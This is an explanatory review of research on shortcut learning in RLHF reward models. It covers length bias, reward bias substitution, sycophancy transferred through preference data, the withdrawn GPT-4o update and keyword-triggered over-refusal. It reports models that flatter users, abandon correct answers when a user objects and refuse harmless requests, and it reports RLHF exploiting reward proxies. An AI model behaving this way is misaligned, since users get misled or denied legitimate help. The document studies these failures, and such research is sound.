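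But after RLHF with the averaged reward, summaries were still twice as long as before, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled in length. All five reward models had the same error. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning moving the outputs far from the preference data, where the reward models all extrapolate in the same way.

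Researchers constructed the distribution shifts in Waterbirds and HANS to expose shortcuts, whereas RLHF training itself causes a shift towards whatever the reward model overvalues. A reward model can therefore do well on held-out preference pairs and still be a bad guide for training.

Some changes had no visible source in the preference labels. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained lists, but after RLHF about 50% of replies did. When the reward measured only whether a summary was consistent with its source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that short responses were a simple way to score well.

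### Length as a real preference

The shortcut account assumes that length is a proxy, but raters may have preferred longer answers because they often contain more information. If so, or if raters simply like long answers, the reward model has learned its labels correctly and is not taking a shortcut.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right response length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation for a five-year-old usually wants a full one, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. If so, a reward model is wrong to always favour length, and also wrong to ignore it.

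The correlation between reward and length cannot settle this, because length and content vary together in ordinary answers. Pairs matched on content can. Take an answer, write a second version that has the same content at a different length, and show both versions to the raters and to the reward model. There are three informative results:

- If the reward model scores the longer version higher but the raters do not, the model is using length as a shortcut.
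- If both favour the longer version, the model has learned a preference that the raters really have, whether or not the developers want it.
- If neither does, the original correlation came from the content.

A second set of pairs, equal in length but different in content, would show whether the reward model can recognise quality at all.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, ran the reward model's half of this test. They took 49,861 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, and had a small reward model choose between the two responses. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each response to match the other's length without changing its meaning, for example by adding filler or removing repetition. If the reward model reversed its choice on more than half of the rewritten versions, they counted the original choice as driven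 by length. This happened in 23,651 pairs, or 47%.

That is strong evidence that the reward model responds to length itself, but the rate does not apply to preference data in general, because Kim and colleagues selected pairs in which the longer response had won. A reversal after padding the short answer points clearly to length, since padding adds nothing useful. Shortening the long answer may remove some detail, even though Kim and colleagues used a classifier to filter out rewrites that changed the meaning.

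They did not collect human judgements of the rewritten pairs, so they can't say how often the reward model was reproducing its raters' preferences. They cite earlier studies in which human annotators also often preferred the longer of two responses with the same content. If that is common, part of the length bias is in the labels, and that part belongs with the cases in which trainers reward the proxy.

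The objection is weaker for the outputs of RLHF, because a reward model can learn raters' preferences correctly for the lengths in the data and still be wrong about longer outputs. Raters who slightly prefer a somewhat longer summary may not prefer one twice as long. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model, not trained on the preference data, to compare the outputs with those of the starting model. The outputs' win rate eventually fell as training moved them further from the starting model's.

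### What correction costs

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data so that longer and shorter responses win about equally often, whatever the difference in length. Singhal and colleagues found that this removed the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT (from 0.72 to −0.13), but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, yet the outputs after RLHF were shorter than the starting model's and beat those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed (0.67 to 0.62), although length on its own no longer predicted the label. Perhaps the preferred responses there had other features that usually accompany length.

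Bu and colleagues measured the downside separately for pairs in which the longer response was preferred and pairs in which the shorter one was. They used Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, on WebGPT, and compared balancing with ODIN, which has the reward model score quality and length separately and then discards the length score.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when the shorter response won | Errors when the longer response won |
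|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% |
| Bu and colleagues' method | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% |

Removing the correlation lowered accuracy by three to four points and more than doubled the errors in the last column. Bu and colleagues classify the pairs in that column as "length-sensitive" because the chosen response was not the shorter one. They describe these as queries for which users legitimately want a fuller answer, but they did not examine the questions to decide this. Any reward model that stops favouring length will make more errors on these pairs and fewer on the others, whatever the questions are about.

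The fall in overall accuracy does not show that length was a real preference either. The test pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so removing any feature that predicts the label there will lower accuracy, just as ignoring the background would on ordinary Waterbirds pictures. The fall does show that neither method improved the reward model's scoring of quality enough to make up for the lost cue.

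Bu and colleagues' own method keeps a length score but varies its weight with the prompt. Its accuracy gain over the ordinary reward model was small, and on two other base models its accuracy was 1.2 and 0.3 points lower. After RLHF, however, GPT-4o judged its answers better than the ordinary method's in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%, with the rest tied. For balancing, the figures were 25% and 45%.

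Kim and colleagues used their rewritten pairs as training data instead. Where matching the lengths had reversed a reward model's choice, they trained on the length-matched pair with the reversed label, so the new label came from a reward model, not a person. They also added pairs of equal length in which one response had worse content. On human-labelled pairs in which the preferred response was much shorter, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. That removes a strong bias, but 49% is no better than guessing, and the retrained model also averaged only 50.6% on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark with the apology skew. Even so, RLHF with this reward model roughly halved the length of the answers and raised their length-controlled win rate against a stronger model from 19% to 37%.

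Zhao, Cai and colleagues write in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that earlier corrections for length bias either do not describe the form of the bias or assume that reward rises linearly with length. If the true relationship is curved, a linear correction will be too strong at some lengths and too weak at others.

### Reward bias substitution

A correction for length might also work as intended but make something else worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that removing one proxy from a reward does not remove the pressure to score highly, so reinforcement learning can exploit any proxies that remain. BERT similarly replaced one shortcut with another in the HANS experiments when it learned a new rule about passive premises, though there the added data created the new shortcut.

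They study corrections of the form

r_new(y) = r(y) − g · length(y)

where g is the weight that length gets in the best linear approximation of the reward, alongside other features such as confidence. The researcher estimates g on a fixed set of responses. On that set, the correction brings the weight of length to exactly zero and leaves the weights of the other features unchanged, so a check on the same set will always look like a success. But RLHF then produces different responses, on which the features may be related to the reward and to each other in other ways.

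Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can rule out this problem. They construct four cases with the same responses, reward model, correction and true quality, which differ only in the language model that RLHF starts from. After training, quality improves without side effects in the first case and improves while another proxy grows in the second. In the third, another proxy grows without any improvement in quality, and in the fourth, quality falls. Every benchmark on the fixed responses gives identical results for all four, even if it uses the true quality. The proof uses a simple mathematical model, so it shows that the four outcomes can be indistinguishable, but not how often each occurs. Measuring quality and the other proxies on the trained models' own responses distinguishes the four cases, but only for proxies that somebody has thought to measure.

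Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens and repeated each setting with four random seeds, which makes 12 training runs. Between no penalty and the strongest one:

- the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens;
- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%;
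- the confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84;
- a measure of how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, and neither did the model's tendency to give in to a user who disagreed. RLHF without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

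It's less clear that the damage came from optimisation pressure moving to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging and that reward models tend to score confident answers highly. But a model might hedge less just because hedges take up tokens, and answer less accurately because it has less room to work out the answer. Both could happen even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. Running the same penalty with a reward model whose scores are known not to depend on confidence would help separate these explanations. The experiment also used only one language model and one reward model.

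Their second experiment tested published corrections on five reward models, selecting the highest-scoring of several answers instead of training a language model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the length effect from a finished reward model's scores and subtracts it, which takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses. In its own experiments, the correction gave consistent gains across four combinations of language model and reward model. In Lamparth and colleagues' test on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to all prompts. But selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the four strongest reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers. For three of them, this length bias was stronger than the original one, whatever its direction had been.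 On a set of school mathematics problems, all five gave higher scores to longer answers, and the same four did so more strongly than before the correction. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on reducing such biases. To call a correction successful, they require evidence of both the quality of the resulting outputs and the change in other proxies. None of the papers reported both, though twelve reported an improvement in the outputs. The corrections may still have worked, but the evidence is incomplete. Length can be tied to other proxies in ways that are hard to guess. In 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter. A developer who penalises length could therefore be encouraging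 flattery.

### Reweighting by susceptibilities

Subtracting a length term requires the researcher to decide in advance what form the bias takes. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) start from the behaviour they want and calculate how much weight to give each training pair. They trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, as a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs.

They specified the behaviour with RM-Bench, which presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In Easy pairs, the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In Hard pairs, the wrong answer is, so these are the off-diagonal cases. In Normal pairs, the styles match. The ordinary reward model scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard.

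The method then has three steps. Wang and colleagues sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model, all of which still fit the training data well. For each training pair z and each part of the benchmark, they calculate a susceptibility:

χ(z) = −Cov( benchmark loss, loss on z − average training loss )

The covariance is taken across the altered versions. If the versions that fit pair z unusually well also do well on the Hard pairs, the susceptibility is negative, and giving z more weight should reduce the Hard loss. Finally, they solved for the smallest set of weight changes that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard ones, and trained a new reward model with those weights. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, and for these they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

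Averaged over five runs, accuracy on Hard pairs rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy pairs fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5 points and accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 1.4. The new model relied much less on style but was no better at judging answers whose style matched, so most of the gain came from moving errors from Hard pairs to Easy ones. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat questions but stayed at about 29% on code.

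The weights reflected more than response length. Their correlation with the difference in length was only −0.23, and when Wang and colleagues reweighted pairs by length alone, Hard accuracy exceeded Easy accuracy and RewardBench 2 scores fell much more than with the original weights. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in the 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they depend on properties of the data as well as the model.

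The most serious side effect was that the new reward model often scored a needless refusal above an answer. RM-Bench tests for this with safety prompts that a model should answer, where the wrong response is a refusal. On the Easy version of these pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which a fuller answer had beaten a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed it. Needless refusals are usually short, so the correction for verbosity had also weakened the evidence against them.

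Separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and the two kinds of safety prompt reduced the loss of Easy accuracy to 5.6 points and still raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points, but the fall on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points. Neither benchmark is an independent check, because the target and the main test both came from RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Both benchmarks also use fixed sets of responses, and Lamparth and colleagues proved that such evidence cannot show what happens once a language model trains against the reward.

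## Flattery, agreement and tone in preference data

Flattery, agreement and tone are harder to measure than length, which only takes a word count, and they are usually detected with a language model. Researchers have paid most attention to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, often at the cost of accuracy.

### Agreement with the user as a predictor of preference

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they sometimes gave up correct answers when the user asked if they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

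To find out whether human feedback encouraged this, they sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a regression that predicts the rater's choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

Here φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is that feature's regression weight. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

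Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response was preferred, though not always the strongest one. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. These effects were small, with no single feature changing that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. But longer answers had a similar advantage in WebGPT, and RLHF there more than doubled output length.

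Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. On 266 common misconceptions, it scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user's mistake above a plain correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the effect of agreement, because the plain correction gave no explanation, while the agreeing response was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored lower 45% of the time.

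Crowd-workers also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up and did not hold the misconceptions, so their errors probably came from being persuaded rather than from enjoying agreement. A reward model that learns these wrong labels is not taking a shortcut, whichever explanation is right.

One result does look like a shortcut. Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, with the user asking for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledging the request. The same reward model then selected more truthful responses. It could evidently detect some falsehoods that it normally scored highly, much as the Waterbirds network encoded bird features that its last layer underweighted.

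Using the ordinary reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three measured forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning against the same model increased two of them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference data cannot be its only source.

### Response pairs that differ in one trait

In ordinary responses, agreement may come with other things that raters like. To separate them, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add more of one trait, then rewrite the result to remove that trait. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original answer, because any rewrite by GPT-4o also changes other things, and both rewrites have those changes.

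They tested length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims with little detail). For sycophancy, they used questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, so the study includes the human judgments that Kim and colleagues left out of their matched-pair test of length.

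Four open reward models, all trained on a collection called Skywork, scored the same pairs. On average, their choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, a rate the paper calls miscalibration. The table also shows how this rate changed after the remedy described below. The share of unanimous votes is calculated from the agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report.

| Trait | Reward models choose the version with it | Raters choose it | Raters unanimous | Change in miscalibration after the remedy, in points (95% interval) |
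|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 42% | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | less often than raters | about 50% | 22% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The reward models' strongest preference was for structure, which the human raters shared. Jargon and vagueness are better candidates for shortcuts, because the reward models favoured them far more than people did. Surprisingly, these reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. But GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, so a developer who replaces human raters with such judges could add sycophancy to the labels.

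Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response was structured, raters had preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had preferred it just 54.4% of the time, yet on the rewritten pairs the reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. Vagueness was related to human preference in about the same way in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, so the labels do not obviously explain why the reward models favoured it.

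Across the five traits, the average correlation between having more of the trait and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. The shortcut account predicts that a weak skew will grow into a strong preference if the trait is much easier to use than quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure how easily the reward models could use either the traits or quality.

### What counterfactual pairs achieved

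They tried to correct this by adding counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither response had the trait, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. They then fine-tuned the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each trait, sometimes mixing in ordinary examples.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often reward models and people chose the trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The paper reports these reductions as 6.9% and 10.6%, but both figures are percentage points. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

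The gain was modest partly because the reward models had no excess preference for structure or sycophancy to remove. Training against these traits moved the models further from the raters' preferences, although both changes were within the margin of error. Only the improvements on jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance.

The human votes used as the standard were also unreliable on some traits. Three people flipping coins would agree unanimously 25% of the time, and the raters were unanimous on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Raters could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer, but the majority vote on these two traits was still close to noise, so no reward model could match it much more than half the time. Agreement was highest on vagueness, where the raters were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

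In the new pairs, the trait appeared in every worse response and in none of the better ones, so the data favoured the rule "avoid this trait" as much as the rule "judge the content". Separating the two rules would require pairs in which the better response has the trait, such as a technical answer to a specialist. Adding only balloon questions to a refusal dataset leaves a similar gap.

### Correcting several proxies at once

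Reward models can rely on several proxies at once, and Lamparth and colleagues' experiments with length penalties showed that removing them one at a time is risky. In another experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled the counterfactual pairs for length, jargon and vagueness. The reward models' preference for all three fell, and RewardBench accuracy dropped by about 0.9%.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a more general method called PRISM. They first score every response on a list of possible proxies. Simple rules measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. They then train the reward model to minimise

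−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ · Σ corr(r, proxy)²

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). K is a number between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the two responses have similar proxy scores. Subtracting it demands a larger margin on those pairs, where the proxies cannot explain the preference. The last term penalises any correlation between the reward and each proxy within a batch of examples.

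The penalty on correlation probably produces most of the effect. Ye and colleagues never set λ₁ above 0.1, and for an undecided model, a value of 0.1 raises the slope of the loss on a perfectly matched pair only from 0.5 to about 0.525. Their list of scored attributes includes helpfulness, which is close to the intended feature, so penalising it could remove some of what the reward model should learn.

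PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, against 87.0 for the best competing method, and 71.0 on RM-Bench, against 70.1. The competing models on RM-Bench had different training data, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that PRISM is better. PRISM's reward had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with the other two.

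However, PRISM scored only 46.9% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more impressive style, and five of its twelve competitors did better. One possible reason is that its list had no measure of formatting. Another is that a near-zero correlation across different prompts can hide a bias among answers to the same prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues found for length. Ye and colleagues did check some results on new outputs: language models they optimised with PRISM won more comparisons on AlpacaEval than those optimised with three other reward models, and their answers were of moderate length.

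DynaCF, a method from Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, reduces the influence of training pairs whose ranking depends on surface features. Before training, simple rules produce edited versions of each preferred response with neutral formatting, verbosity, tone or stock phrases. During training, the method repeatedly checks how much these edits change the current reward model's margin over the rejected response. The average change, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the ranking, gives a sensitivity s, and the pair then counts with weight

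w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

For example, if removing the formatting reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.2 and the preferred response still scores higher, s is 0.8 and the pair has a fifth of its normal weight.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Easy | Normal | Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 90.2% |
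| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues' reweighting mostly moved errors from Hard pairs to Easy ones. DynaCF improved accuracy on Hard pairs with almost no loss on Easy pairs, and it also improved accuracy on Normal pairs, where the two responses match in style. That suggests the reward models became somewhat better at judging content, though the smaller model still scored 50.0% on Hard pairs, no better than guessing.

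When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivities once before training and kept them fixed, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the accuracy from ordinary training. They suggest this happened because the reward model had not yet formed the preferences that the edits are meant to test at that point. If so, a developer cannot identify the harmful pairs from the dataset alone.

Liu and colleagues edited only the preferred responses and did not train a language model against the resulting reward. Both methods also require someone to name the proxies in advance, which is easy for formatting and stock phrases but not for every trait.

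### Transfer through neutral preference pairs

A model can also become more sycophantic even when nothing in its preference data looks sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model released with its training data and intermediate versions. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then objected to the answer in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to claiming that a textbook disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

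Most of the increase came from one half of the DPO data. In those 125,000 pairs, the preferred response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Nobody compared the two responses, because the larger model's answers are usually better. On the sycophancy test, Qwen3-32B gave up correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%.

Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35% (38% in the paper's appendix). Reversing the labels, so that the small model's responses were preferred, produced a rate of 0.6%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions to 39%, from 56% before DPO.

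Blank and colleagues searched the pairs for a visible cause and found none:

- Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. In eleven of them the user corrected a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false objection.
- A language model acting as judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones.
- When exactly one response endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time.

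By these measures, the labels discouraged agreeing with false claims, yet the trained model agreed with them more often. Shortcut learning requires a proxy that predicts the label, and agreement did not predict the label here.

DPO itself suggests an explanation. If model C writes every preferred response and model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

r(y) = ln( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

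where p_C(y) is the probability that C would write response y. Training therefore moves the student towards anything that C does more often than R, whether or not it makes an answer better. Blank and colleagues approximated this ratio by the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of that ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses had a similar effect to DPO, but supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase.

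This case fits a badly chosen signal better than a shortcut, because the labels recorded which model wrote a response, not which response was better. The shortcut account can be stretched to cover it by treating "written by the larger model" as the proxy, which predicts the label perfectly, with no counterexamples. But a person could not notice that property in a response, ask GPT-4o to rewrite it or add it to PRISM's list. The failure also appeared in a kind of conversation that the data barely contained, so comparing responses in which the proxy and quality disagree would not have revealed it. Under this account, the student may copy any of the teacher's habits, with no indication of which ones to test for.

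Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 preference pairs that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy, but this did not reduce it. Training on larger random subsets of the data produced more sycophancy, from 14% with 10,000 pairs to 33% with 100,000, so the effect seems to come from small contributions across the whole dataset. Sycophancy was lower, at 21%, after training on only the half of OLMo 3's data in which GPT-4.1 picked the preferred responses from those of many models.

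In other datasets, some pairs carry more of a hidden trait than others. Logit-linear selection scores a pair by how much an instruction such as "yield to social pressure" would favour the preferred response over the rejected one. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected this way from a general preference dataset made several student models more sycophantic, although the pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy. The paper also proposes detecting the trait by searching for the instruction that best accounts for the preferences in the data. The recovered instructions described the trait but also included some invented content, such as a passage about carbohydrates in one of them. On OLMo 3's pairs, however, Blank and colleagues found that the selected subset produced little or no more sycophancy than a random one.

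The transferred behavior was also narrower than general sycophancy. When the user's objection named a specific wrong answer, OLMo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, so the rate had little room to rise. Qwen3-32B gave in to these objections slightly less often than Qwen3-0.6B (54% against 59%), so the larger teacher was not more sycophantic in every respect. All the students were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

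Other evidence also indicates that models learn to give in to users during post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. They distinguish this from another sycophantic behaviour with a different origin, which may partly explain why Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

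### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and withdrew it the following week. OpenAI called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" in its statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and explained that it had been trying to improve the model's default personality. In another part of the statement, reproduced in a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company explained that it trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that for this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

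On that account, the fault was mainly in the training signal. If users tend to approve of flattery in the moment, a model that flatters them has learned what the ratings reward, even though they may be worse off later. OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight fits this diagnosis. After OpenAI's second postmortem, *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (Constellation Research, 2025) reported the company's view that developers should test for behaviour problems as they would for any safety risk.

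A shortcut could still have contributed. Users may have approved of answers that were both useful and warm, and the model may have learned the warmth because it was easier to produce. In that case the ratings were sound, but they covered too few plain, useful answers to separate warmth from usefulness. OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by showing users the same answer with and without the flattery and asking them again some weeks later.

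## Sensitive words as triggers for refusal

The vocabulary of harmful requests is an obvious proxy for harm in refusal training. Lucas Beyer, a machine-learning researcher, remarked in 2024 that the easiest way for a model to reach a low loss on safety data is a shortcut triggered by keywords, in which it detects a topic and switches into one refusal mode. This hypothesis combines two proxies, the word and the topic. A model that refuses whenever "kill" appears will answer a question about murder that avoids the word, while a model that refuses the whole topic will decline that question and also a history student's question about an assassination. Both models refuse some harmless requests, so counting those refusals does not show which proxy a model has learned.

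### XSTest and small safety datasets

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues built XSTest to measure this kind of refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words harmlessly, as the balloon question does, and 200 unsafe prompts written as contrasts to them. A model has to do well on both sets, since one that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts. Because the unsafe prompts resemble the safe ones, XSTest provides little evidence about how models handle harmful requests that sound innocent, like the question about the neighbour's email.

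In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues added safety examples to the ordinary instructions they used to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA models. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the models' answers to harmful requests much safer. Adding too many made the models refuse safe prompts that only looked like unsafe ones.

The shortcut account predicts this, because more examples of the same kind repeat the same correlation between alarming words and refusal. But a simpler explanation also predicts it, namely that a model trained on more refusals becomes more likely to refuse any doubtful request.

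Newer models still show the effect. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three pretrained models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 6.0% to 59.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.4% to 36.0% in Gemma-2-9B and from 17.2% to 62.4% in Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal rose even though the training data contained four answered ordinary prompts for every safety prompt.

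### What remains when the harm is removed

Much of the wording in a harmful request is harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of someone who asks for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The deception is harmful, but making a video and asking "can you help me" are not, and in the training data a refusal follows all of them. They define refusal triggers as the linguistic cues that remain in a harmful training request after removing those that directly indicate harmful intent. On this definition, the alarming word is not itself a trigger. The triggers are closer to Beyer's topic.

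To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each request and write a cleaned version that kept those events. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet legally. If GPT-4o refused to answer the cleaned version, they repeated the extraction. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three levels, as a paraphrase, with one element removed, and with any number removed.

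Their training loss weighs two kinds of example:

loss = α · (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on ordinary answers)

They started from a version of Llama 3 that someone had fine-tuned to stop refusing. Before safety training, it refused 3.6% of the triggers. After SFT with α = 0.2, it refused 71.4% of the triggers, 70.6% of the paraphrases, 64.3% of the versions with one element dropped and 45.4% of the loosest versions. With α = 1, it refused every trigger and 96.4% of the loosest versions. We can learn little from this last run, because the ordinary answers have no weight at α = 1, so a model that refuses everything fits the data perfectly.

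The decline at α = 0.2 supports the account, but the rewriting may also have made the requests blander, and the experiment did not test unrelated harmless requests at the same setting. Another of their experiments suggests that the model would have refused many of those too. When they trained the same model on refusals plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, it refused 57% of everyday requests and 96% of grade-school maths problems. The weighting may differ between the two experiments, but a shortcut based on sensitive words does not explain why the model refused maths problems. It may have learned some general difference between Alpaca instructions and all other requests.

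Xue and colleagues also compared internal representations in a Llama 2 model trained with α = 1. For each everyday request, they found the refusal triggers with the most similar representations, averaging over the later layers at the last token. Refused requests were closer to the triggers than answered requests were. The researchers treat this as strong evidence that triggers act as anchors for refusal. However, the trained model refused about 95% of the triggers, and at the last token the later layers probably already reflect whether the model is about to refuse. A request and a trigger could therefore have similar representations because the model is about to refuse both. Measuring similarity in the model before safety training would remove that circularity.

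Their remedy is to use the cleaned requests, paired with helpful answers, as the ordinary data. There were only 248 of them.

| Uncensored Llama 3 | Everyday requests refused | Harmless requests modelled on harmful ones refused | Maths problems refused | Hard over-refusal prompts refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 5.0% | 10% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
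| Refusals + 22,000 Alpaca examples | 57.2% | 96% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals + 248 cleaned requests | 21.1% | 56% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

In Xue and colleagues' SFT results, covering two models and five harmless benchmarks, refusals were higher than before safety training in nine of the ten comparisons and equal, at zero, in the other, although they write that this method brought refusals below that level. Still, 248 well-chosen examples reduced refusals of harmless requests far more than 22,000 generic ones, with a modest increase in the share of harmful requests answered. The increase was larger under reinforcement learning, where that share rose from 8.2% with Alpaca to 25.3% with the cleaned requests. All these figures come from searching responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a useless response without such a phrase counts as an answer.

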